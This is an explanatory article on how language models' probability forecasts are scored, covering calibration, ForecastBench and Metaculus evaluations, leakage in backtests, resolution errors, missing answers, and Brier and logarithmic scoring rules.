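# Scoring language models' probability forecasts: calibration, discrimination and track records

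## What a forecasting track record is, for a person and for a language model

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 that a forecaster gives for an event before learning its outcome. "A 70% chance of rain tomorrow" is an example. Meteorologists have worked with these forecasts for more than half a century, and researchers have collected them from pundits and volunteers on wars, elections and prices. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce them too. A researcher types a question in ordinary words, and the model returns a percentage. Once the outcomes are known, the researcher can score the model's percentages in the same way as a person's.

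A track record is the set of a forecaster's scored forecasts on resolved questions. A forecast can be scored only after its question is resolved, meaning officially settled as yes or no. Resolution requires a criterion and a date. For example, in early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI forecasters whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026. After that date, someone can resolve the question by checking the filings. A track record excludes forecasts on open questions and remarks like "a deal is quite possible", which fit any outcome.

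### What one outcome can show

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain and it rains. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, start from this case and ask whether the forecast was wrong. The rain alone cannot answer this, because a 25% forecast allows for rain one time in four, and this may have been one of those times. A dry day would not have shown that the forecast was right either, since it would also have been consistent with a forecast of 10% or 40%. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Rain after a forecast of 2% may fairly lower one's opinion of the forecaster, but even a good forecaster will occasionally see such an outcome.

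A collection of forecasts is much easier to judge than a single one. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, and 15% of them happened, while pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% happened. Bad luck could explain any one of these misses, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap across the whole set.

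Luck affects the results of a small set of forecasts more than those of a large one. If a forecaster gives 70% on ten unrelated questions and that probability is exactly right for each, between five and nine of the events will happen in about 92% of such sets, so a count of five would be little evidence against the forecaster. With a thousand unrelated questions, the share that happens will be between about 67% and 73% in 95% of sets, and a share of 50% would be strong evidence that 70% was too high.

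The forecasts in such a set need not concern the same event, or even similar ones. Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that this kind of check does not require repeated trials under constant conditions, as a check on a coin would. One collects all the days on which the forecaster gave roughly a 30% chance of rain, whatever the season, and counts how many were wet. The check also does not assume that each day had a "true" probability of rain. Dawid doubts that such a probability has much practical meaning, because forecasters might never agree on which days were alike in all relevant respects. The check can therefore be used for questions about politics or companies, where nobody can rerun the event and few events are closely alike.

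### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

If 20 of 100 yes/no questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the events given that probability happened. The forecaster has simply given the base rate, the share of all these events that happen. These forecasts have no discrimination, because the events that happened got the same probability as those that did not, so they don't help anyone decide which of the 100 events to prepare for. A 20% base rate is realistic. In the tournament for AI forecasters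 that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved no.

An alarmist might put 95% on each of the 20 events that happen and 60% on each of the 80 that do not. Discrimination is perfect, because every event that happens gets a higher probability than every event that does not. But the probabilities are far too high overall, averaging 67% when only 20% of the events happen. None of the events at 60% happen, while the 95% forecasts are slightly too low because all of those events do. A user who has the alarmist's past record can correct much of the error by reading 60% as "no", provided that the habit persists. The user cannot do this with the base-rate forecaster's answers, because they are all the same.

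Probabilities that are too close to 50% can hide good discrimination, just as probabilities that are too high can. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, imagine a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that does not. This forecaster is always on the right side of 50% but scores only 51% on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%.

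Calibration by itself is a weak requirement, as the base-rate forecaster shows. Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who chooses numbers partly at random, by a suitable rule, will almost certainly end up calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even without knowing any meteorology. A stricter test might require calibration on rainy-season days and dry-season days separately, or on the days that follow a wet day. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that any two sequences of forecasts that pass a demanding version of the test must eventually agree with each other. The probabilities they agree on still depend on how much information the forecasters take into account. A forecaster who has read today's newspaper and one who hasn't can both be right to give different probabilities. This matters for language models because some of them search the news before they answer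 and others do not.

### Many questions, or one question many times

A researcher can collect 300 forecasts from a language model by asking it 300 different questions once each, or by asking it one question 300 times. A careless analyst would treat the two sets alike, but they hold very different amounts of evidence about the model's accuracy.

Forecasts on 300 different questions can be compared with 300 outcomes. Some of the outcomes may be related, as when one election decides several questions, and they then provide less information than the same number of independent outcomes. If a model answers one question 300 times, there is only one outcome to compare with its answers. If the answers cluster around 70% and the event happens, the researcher can't call them right or wrong, just as with a single forecast of 70% or the 25% chance of rain. The repeated answers do show how much the model's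 forecast varies from one run to the next, and their average may also be a better forecast than any one of them. GreeneiBot2, the AI system that won Metaculus's tournament in spring 2026, aggregates several runs on each question, which produces one steadier forecast per question but no extra outcomes.

Mistaking repeated answers to one question for new data is less of a danger with people than with language models. A person who has just answered 70% will remember it and probably repeat it to be consistent, so nobody is tempted to ask 300 times. A model that starts each run afresh doesn't remember its earlier answers, and its answers vary a little between runs, which makes them look new.

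### Confidence in an answer

Language models also produce probabilities that their own answers are correct. For example, someone might ask a model for the height of the Eiffel Tower and then ask how likely its answer is to be correct, and the model might give 80%. A person can check in a reference book whether the answer is correct, and the probability is then scored in the same way as a forecast of rain. Dawid notes that much of the early theoretical work on calibration in people dealt with similar quiz-like quantities, such as the freezing point of mercury.

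Confidence in quiz answers and forecasts of future events are scored in similar ways, but they concern different kinds of question. The height of a tower is a settled fact that may have appeared many times in the model's training text, whereas nobody could have looked up in January whether a company would file papers by March. The base rates also differ. If 20% of the forecast events happen, the base rate is 20% for every forecaster, but the base rate for confidence in answers is the model's own accuracy. A model that gets 90% of a quiz right and a model that gets 40% right are therefore giving probabilities for different events, even on the same quiz, and comparing their confidence scores takes more care than comparing two forecasters on the same hundred questions. For these reasons, a good record on quiz questions is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

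On a yes/no question about the future, a model's confidence in its answer can be converted into a probability for the event. A model that answers "no" with 70% confidence when asked whether a filing will happen by March has in effect given the filing a probability of 30%. Whoever records the forecast has to enter 30%, because entering 70% would show the filing as likely when the model thought it unlikely.

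### What is unusual about a model as a forecaster

Forecasts from people cost more than forecasts from language models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that using a team of superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, originally set 1,000 questions per round for models and 200 for people. Half of the models' questions were about pairs of events, and the model had to give a probability for each combination of outcomes. People weren't given these questions because expert time costs too much. *ForecastBench* gave teams entering models 24 hours to answer, so that they had less time to game the system, and set as many as 1,000 questions so that nobody could practically answer them by hand in that time.

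Language models can answer many questions quickly, so their track records are limited mainly by the supply of questions and known outcomes. AI can help supply the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes an AI system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them several months later. The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that about 95% of the resolutions were accurate. An error in one outcome out of twenty is tolerable for many purposes, though it adds noise to every score. The wait of several months is harder to shorten, because a live test can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

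A researcher can also rerun a model on the same question with one thing changed, which is impossible with a person who has already thought the question through. A model can exist in any number of copies, and one copy's record is evidence about all the others run under the same conditions. The copies also share any systematic errors. Differently named entries in a competition may therefore be less distinct than they appear. For example, the 65 bots that Metaculus itself ran in spring 2026 included GPT-5.2 at two different settings.

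Keeping the conditions the same means keeping more than the model fixed, because a model usually forecasts with a scaffold of prompts, search tools and aggregation steps. GreeneiBot2, for example, runs several news and web searches in parallel before any model gives a number. The track record belongs to the whole system, and changing the search tool makes a somewhat different forecaster. During the 2025 tournament, Metaculus let outside developers change their bots, for example by switching to a newer model, but kept its own bots fixed for the quarter. A developer's score for the season may therefore combine the records of several systems.

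Finally, developers replace their models within months, whereas a person who forecast well in 2015 may still be forecasting. Some ForecastBench questions resolve ten years after the forecast, when hardly anyone will be using the model that made it.

### Two live evaluations

Most of the evidence on how well models forecast comes from two projects that use questions about future events. The alternative is a backtest, which uses questions that have already been resolved and a model that is supposed to know only what was known before then. Karger and colleagues give reasons to distrust backtests. Developers keep training models on more recent text, so a fixed set of questions soon goes out of date. A model's knowledge cutoff is often an estimate, and later rounds of training may add newer facts. Questions about future events avoid these problems because nobody knows the answers yet.

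The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has two types of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). Dataset questions come from software that fills in templates from public data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. In the original design, each dataset question required forecasts for eight resolution dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Each market question required one forecast, which the institute scored provisionally against the platform's crowd forecast until the question resolved. Since a relaunch in autumn 2025, the institute has published 500 questions every two weeks, half of each type, and given entrants 24 hours to answer, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster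 to the test on ForecastBench*. A Baseline leaderboard ranks models without extra tools, and a Tournament leaderboard allows any scaffold and lists each entry 50 days after submission. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, before the models they are compared with came out, so it adjusts statistically for differences in question difficulty. With that adjustment, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute also warns there that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the result, criticizes the benchmark in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It fairly objects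 that the overall score gives the two types equal weight, although the data series suit machines, and that every question is yes/no.

FutureEval, a series that Metaculus has run since 2024 and gave its current name in February 2026, has three parts: a model leaderboard, bot tournaments and a human baseline. For the leaderboard, Metaculus puts most of its open questions to all the major models with one simple, fixed prompt and usually the same news search service, so that differences in score come mainly from the models. It counts only forecasts from the first year after a model's first forecast, because performance tends to worsen as training data ages. The bot tournaments are open to outside developers using their own scaffolds. The main one repeats every four months with $50,000 in prizes, and a smaller one runs every two weeks. Questions may ask for a yes/no probability, probabilities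 over several options or a whole distribution over a number. The human baseline consists of the platform's community and of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026 the main tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, with their forecasts hidden from the bots. The human sample is much smaller than one would like, but people and bots forecast the same events in the same months, which ForecastBench has not been able to offer since 2024. In the latest season, which had 274 bots, the Pros finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, finds that chance could easily explain this margin.

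## Collecting probability answers that can be scored

To build a track record, the researcher fixes the questions and the rules for resolving them, freezes the forecaster, asks the questions, stores each answer with a time stamp, waits for the outcomes, resolves the questions and scores the answers. The order matters because choices made after the outcomes are known can improve the score without improving the forecasts. For example, a researcher who tries ten prompts and reports only the best-scoring one will probably get a worse score with that prompt on new questions.

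Bastani and colleagues describe how ForecastBench follows this order on a fixed timetable. Its software draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due and publishes them when the 24-hour answering period starts. The institute publishes every entrant's forecasts a day after the deadline and starts resolving them on day 14, so anyone can download the forecasts before resolution starts and check later that nobody has changed them.

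### Writing and choosing the questions

A forecasting question must specify how it will be resolved before anyone can score the answers to it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) use language models to write questions from news articles. Each question comes with a short background, a source that will settle the answer, a date and a format for the answer. One question is who Ukraine's new prime minister will be by 17 July 2025, and the answer must be the full name as it appears in the Ukrainian parliament's official announcement. Without such details, two careful people could resolve the question differently, for instance if parliament voted late on the 17th and published the result the next day.

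Most drafts fail to meet this standard. The AI system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* wrote 14,073 drafts to produce 1,499 questions. Each question had to get the top rating from separate AI checkers for quality, clarity and resolvability. The system also searched the web while drafting, because without a search the models wrote questions about plans that had already changed, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already been delayed to 2026. Expert forecasters then rated 149 questions and still rejected 12 as ambiguous or flawed and found another 25 trivial or uninteresting.

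The choice of questions also determines what kind of forecasting the score measures. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that prediction platforms reflect their users' interests. Polymarket leans toward cryptocurrency prices and sports, and Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. Paleka and colleagues also criticize ForecastBench because 3,353 of the 6,402 questions in its bank concerned security and defense, nearly all of them from one database of armed conflict. This criticism applies less to the questions forecasters receive, because in the original design Karger and colleagues drew an equal number from each source and tried to spread them evenly over the topics within it. Equal shares are still a choice, though, and a model that is good at sports and bad at economics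 would get a different average score under a different mix. Whatever rule is used to select questions, the researcher should write it down before collecting any answers and keep every question it selects.

### Freezing the forecaster and keeping a log

Freezing the forecaster means leaving the model and its scaffold unchanged until it has answered every question in the set. The log should record everything that could have affected an answer.

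| What to log | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | One product name can cover several models, and the track record belongs to only one of them |
| Full prompt, including the date and any market price in it | Wording can shift the probabilities, and a model may simply copy a price |
| Tools, searches and the pages they returned | An auditor needs them to look for leaks, and another model can be tested on the same evidence |
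| Sampling settings, number of runs, limits on time and steps | They affect how much the answers vary and what happens when the model runs out of time |
| Every answer with its time stamp, including refusals and failed runs | The log can then show that the forecast came before the outcome and that nobody picked the best of several answers |

Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses its words. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the answers vary more from run to run.

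The scaffold can matter as much as the choice between two strong models. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares the company's own research software with model vendors' software, using the same models, prompts and questions. The company measures accuracy mainly with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.5's score was 0.009 better with its vendor's software, at about four times the cost, while Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at the same effort setting. FutureSearch considers a lasting difference of 0.01 substantial, so a log that listed only "GPT-5.5" would omit something important. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the company's results, can list the same model separately under each scaffold.

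Saving the search results separately from the forecasts also lets researchers test models released later. For the 1,499 generated questions, an agent running GPT-5 gathered evidence from the web in October 2025, and a single call to a model then turned that evidence into a probability. Google released Gemini 3 Pro after the evidence was collected, but the researchers could still test it on the same evidence. Its score reflects both Gemini's judgment and GPT-5's searching. Such a test is fair only if the newer model did not learn the outcomes in training.

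A system that makes several attempts at each question shows why every answer has to be kept. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, presents BLF, in which a model searches the web step by step and revises its probability after each step. BLF makes five separate attempts at each question and combines them. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The five probabilities had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In one attempt, the model found that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update, and ended at 28%. The answer was no. Keeping only that attempt would make the system look better than it is, so the rule for combining attempts has to be set before the outcome is known.

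### Getting a probability out of the model

The most common method is to ask the model to state a number. Metaculus has used roughly the same prompt for its own bots since 2024. For yes/no questions it has these parts, in this order:

1. The model is to act as a professional forecaster in a job interview.
2. It gets the question, some background, the resolution criteria with a reminder that they are not yet met, and the fine print.
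3. It gets a news summary, which the prompt attributes to a research assistant.
4. It gets today's date.
5. Before answering, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes".
6. A reminder tells it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.
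7. The last line has to be a probability from 0 to 100%, in a fixed format.

The fixed last line lets software extract the number from several paragraphs of reasoning. The reminder about the status quo is forecasting advice. It probably helps on Metaculus, where most yes/no questions resolve no, but it could hurt on questions about fast-changing events. A score with this prompt therefore partly reflects the judgment of the prompt's author. The prompt also permits 0% and 100%, and the researcher has to decide beforehand whether to accept them, because some scoring rules give an infinite penalty when such a forecast is wrong.

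The facts in a prompt can be out of date. ForecastBench's prompts include a value given as current for the data series in question, but Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger note in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this value is usually ten days old when forecasts are due. Models have to forecast whether the series will later exceed its value on the due date, which Murphy found sometimes differed considerably from the value in the prompt. A model that relies on the prompt's value is then forecasting a slightly different event from the one being scored.

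Models that state a probability in text tend to reuse the same few numbers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. They collected 13,056 answers per model, and the models that answered in text used fewer than 100 distinct values. The researchers also replaced one model's output layer with one that produces a single number, and trained it on hypotheses whose truth they knew. Its answers were 18 to 50 times more finely graded, but its calibration error was about twice that of versions trained to state a number in text (0.066 against 0.032).

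The coarse values do little harm to the Brier score. If the right probability is p and the model states q, the expected penalty for the difference is (p − q)², so rounding to the nearest percentage point adds at most 0.005², or 0.000025. Rounding matters more for rare events. Chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250 both round to 0%, although the second event is four times as likely.

A researcher can also use the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and then picking one. The researcher asks for a one-word answer and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.56 and "No" has 0.24, with the rest spread over other words, the forecast is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24), or 70%. This gives a finely graded number from a single run, but some commercial services do not reveal token probabilities.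 The method also works poorly when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning usually contains a conclusion already, so the probability of "Yes" mostly reflects how likely the next word is to agree with that conclusion.

The remaining option is to ask for a plain yes or no many times and use the share of yes answers as the probability. This works with any model, but it is expensive and imprecise. Twenty runs can only give multiples of 5%, and if the model's long-run share is 70%, the share in twenty runs will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A more basic problem is that the share measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, which can be very different from the probability it would state. A model that would give an event a 70% probability if asked for one may answer yes in all twenty runs, because yes is the better guess each time, and the share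 would then be 100%. Token probabilities can be too extreme for the same reason.

For forecasting, it is usually best to ask the model to state its probability as a number, since that is the quantity that will be scored. The three methods can give different probabilities for the same question, so a track record should not mix them. It also should not mix answers given with and without written reasoning. In the biology experiments, the released version of Qwen3, an open model, gave better answers when it reasoned before answering, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers trained the model to give good probabilities.

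### Live tests and backtests

The main drawback of a live test is the wait for results. FutureSearch describes a developer who changes a prompt today and learns months later whether it helped. By then the news, the questions and the competing bots have changed, and nobody can rerun the last season with the old prompt. Murphy used backtests because ForecastBench accepts only two variants of a system per fortnight and reports on them after 50 days, which is too slow to test each component of BLF separately.

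A backtest can give results the same day. FutureSearch's BTF-3 has 1,907 resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that the company saved before the question resolved. The model can search only those pages. A forecast costs about $1 with a leading model, and one pass through the whole set takes hours and costs around $2,000. A developer can run two versions of a system on the same questions and evidence, then compare them question by question.

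FutureSearch says that rankings from its backtests match rankings from live questions reasonably well. The company has an interest in this claim because its own forecaster leads the benchmark. It acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark by repeatedly tuning a system against it, and it treats live tournaments as the final test. It seems right to use backtests to choose between versions of a system and live questions to establish the chosen version's track record.

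### How answers leak into a backtest

Paleka and colleagues show that models in backtests often have access to later information, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice.

A question's presence in the set can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher gives this question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already been resolved, the answer must be no. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work this out without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues. Halawi's set contains only questions that resolved by January 2024, and one of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the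 answer was yes.

The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Requiring only that the question has resolved is not enough. Murphy's backtest used the roughly 100 of about 250 market questions in each round that had resolved by 10 April 2026. By itself, that rule would include a question with a 2030 deadline if the event happened early, but exclude a similar question if the event had not happened yet. The set would then contain too many "yes" answers, whether or not the model detects the backtest.

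Questions written afterward from news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset containing this question was too specific in the same way, though they admit the judgment is subjective. Simple classifiers could use such shortcuts to get more than 80% of its yes/no questions right. Chandak and colleagues try to reduce the problem by having a second model find and rewrite hints in each question, and they discard any question that still contains the answer. This removes explicit hints, but which events become questions still depends on what the news covers.

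Web search is a larger source of leaks. Many backtests have relied on Google and other search engines to restrict results to pages from before a given date, but Paleka and colleagues show that this filter can fail. When they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and allowed only pages from January to September 2024, one result mentioned the prize. Even when the pages are old, their ranking can leak later information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine ranks old pages by what interests people now.

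These examples were hand-picked. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is. The researchers took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the search cut-off to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed. With Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the cut-off, and 41% had a page that gave the answer directly. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human ratings for 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighboring levels of severity. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly widespread.

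Late information got in by four routes. Site owners had updated old pages, sidebars on old pages linked to new stories, some pages displayed a wrong date, and some revealed the answer by omission. For example, for a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. A filter that looks only for reports of the event would miss such a page.

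El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of these leaks by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The researchers had chosen questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, so leaks would inflate an average backtest less. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.108 would think the model was a good forecaster, although without leaks it was barely better than always answering 50% on these questions.

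A model may also have information from after its knowledge cut-off, the date after which it is supposed to have none. Developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers and do not guarantee it. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cut-off for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting. A clearer case comes from the standing instructions that companies add to their chatbots. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cut-off was November 2024.

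A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cut-off, provided that nobody updates the model or its instructions afterward. Chandak and colleagues used the release date for Qwen3, which has no published cut-off and gave inconsistent answers when they asked it for one. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, and they tested it on events from May to August. However, using the release date leaves fewer eligible questions, especially for a new model.

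Murphy built four defenses against leaks through search and other tools. The search engine filters pages by date, a second language model reads each result and drops those that contain later information, the data tools return only values from before the cut-off, and the system blocks web addresses that might show the outcome. Murphy then had a different model audit 2,272 search results. The filter had caught 320 of the 341 leaks, and the 21 it missed made up 1.5% of the 1,375 results that reached the forecasting model.

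This is a large improvement on date filters alone, but the 1.5% is a share of search results, and a model reads many results per question. If each result had an independent 1.5% chance of being a leak, a model that read 50 of them would encounter at least one leak about 53% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on certain questions, and many leaks reveal little. The audit also depends on a model that made mistakes, such as flagging one page only because a link on it had a later date in its title. The filter also discarded 577 results that the audit classified as clean (30% of all clean results), so the forecasting model had less legitimate evidence than it would have had in a live test.

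Saving the pages in advance avoids most of this, because nobody can update a saved page. BTF-3 does so, and Chandak and colleagues search monthly archives of news articles, using nothing from the last month before a question resolves. The ranking problem can remain, though. El Lahib and colleagues note that an earlier version of FutureSearch's system used live Google results to order its saved pages.

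### Resolving the questions

Once the dates have passed, someone has to establish what happened. An expert who checked 100 of the 1,499 generated questions needed 13 minutes for each on average, even with help from AI. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours. The researchers instead used three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro and added one based on Claude Opus 4.5 for the 131 questions on which the three disagreed.

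The expert found four errors in the sample of 100. One question was wrongly resolved yes, one was wrongly resolved no, and two should have been annulled (removed from scoring) because nobody could settle them. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any question in the whole set, since they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source met the criteria. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the forecasters in the same evaluation. If it misread a source in the same way when forecasting and when resolving, the mistake would improve its score, so it is better to use different models for the two jobs. Paleka and colleagues report a similar error rate, 1–5%, for another generated set in which an AI search service resolved the questions. Human-run platforms make mistakes too, and Polymarket has had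 several disputed resolutions.

Errors of this size matter when forecasters are close to each other. If 2% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, a forecaster with perfect foresight gets a Brier score of 0.02 instead of 0, which is twice the difference that FutureSearch considers substantial. The errors affect comparisons between forecasters less, because all of them are scored against the same wrong outcomes, but confident forecasters are hurt most. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more severely than the Brier score does, and Paleka and colleagues show that when a steady share of questions is resolved wrongly, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by staying away from 0% and 100%, even when those extremes are justified.

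The log should include the date and source of each resolution, since outcomes can change. ForecastBench resolves its data-series questions with the latest available figures, which their publishers sometimes revise.

### Missing answers

Some answers will be missing, because a model may refuse to give a probability, run out of time or write something the software cannot read. If the average covers only the questions a model answered, skipping hard questions improves the score. Suppose a model would get an average Brier score of 0.05 on 50 easy questions and 0.25 on 50 hard ones. Its overall average would be 0.15 if it answered all of them and 0.05 if it skipped the hard ones. A model can also do this unintentionally, for example by refusing questions about wars, which may be the least predictable ones.

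The researcher therefore needs a rule for missing answers before the test starts. ForecastBench originally filled gaps in market questions with the platform's crowd forecast and gaps in data-series questions with 50%. Karger and colleagues knew that the crowd forecast might seem generous, but did not want to favour entrants who copied it from the platform's website. Dominus (2026) finds in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price on market questions. If ForecastBench had not required an answer to every question, most of them would have gained under the original rule by leaving every market question blank.

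According to Dominus, ForecastBench now fills all missing forecasts with 50% and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions. Filling with 50% removes the incentive to skip questions for any forecaster whose probabilities are right. If the chance of an event is p, a forecaster who says p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, the score a blank would get. An overconfident forecaster could still gain by skipping its worst questions, but the 95% requirement limits how many it can skip.

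Metaculus instead ranks bots by the sum of their scores. Each score measures how much better or worse a bot did than the other participants, and a skipped question adds nothing. In spring 2026, two bots had averages high enough for the top five but finished 41st and 21st because they had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. A high average on 51 questions may be luck, and ranking by the sum gives developers a reason to keep their bots running all season. It also makes a bot's rank depend on how reliably its software runs, as well as on its accuracy.

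Developers can prevent some gaps by building a fallback into the scaffold. BLF stops after ten steps or ten minutes and submits its latest estimate if the model has not given a final answer. The log should distinguish that estimate, which is a real forecast by the system, from a 50% that the organizer fills in. It should also separate refusals from technical failures. A developer can often fix a crash without changing the model, but a new version of the model may refuse different questions, and its score would then cover a different set of real forecasts.

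## Measuring accuracy against a fair baseline

After the questions resolve, a scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the outcome, and the average of these numbers is the track record's score. Most evaluations of language models use the Brier score or the logarithmic score. Either average is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were and what a forecaster could have scored with no skill, for example by giving the base rate or copying a market price.

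### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability q, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scores for this forecast are:

- Brier score: (q − o)²
- Logarithmic score: ln q if the event happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not

The logarithmic score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Reversing its sign gives the log loss, for which lower is better, as with the Brier score.

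Both scores are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score, two lines of algebra show this. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's answer does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. For the log loss, the corresponding penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q equals p.

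The scores differ most in how they treat confident errors.

| Probability given to what actually happened | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If a forecaster gives 99% to an outcome that doesn't happen, their Brier score is already close to the worst possible, so raising the forecast to 99.9% would add less than 0.02. The same change would add 2.3 to the log loss. If the outcome does happen, going from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*.

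The choice between Brier and logarithmic scores affects how much rare events count. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to an event whose true chance is 1%, and another gives 59% to an event whose true chance is 50%. The expected Brier penalty for the error is a hundred times larger for the 59% forecast (0.0081 against 0.000081), while the expected log-loss penalties are almost the same (0.016 for the 59% forecast and 0.014 for the 0.1% forecast). Metaculus chose logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

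The drawback is that one bad forecast can dominate the average log loss. In a record of 100 questions, a 0.1% forecast for an event that happens adds about 0.07 to that average, whereas no single forecast can add more than 0.01 to the average Brier score. A language model can make such a mistake by misreading a date, so developers and organizers often limit the range of forecasts. Metaculus accepts yes/no forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. According to Murphy's revised account of BLF, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the system normally submits nothing below 2% or above 98%. These limits add at most 0.0004 to the Brier score when the model is right, but they prevent BLF from expressing a chance of 1 in 1,000.

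Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper. If an event has a 70% chance, any answer above 50% has the same 70% chance of counting as correct, so a forecaster who answers 99% scores the same as one who answers 70%. Accuracy is also not very informative for rare events, because a forecaster who always answers "no" is 95% accurate when 5% of the events happen. Paleka and colleagues accept it only as a sanity check.

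A score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. In Metaculus's example of rolling a six with a fair die, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

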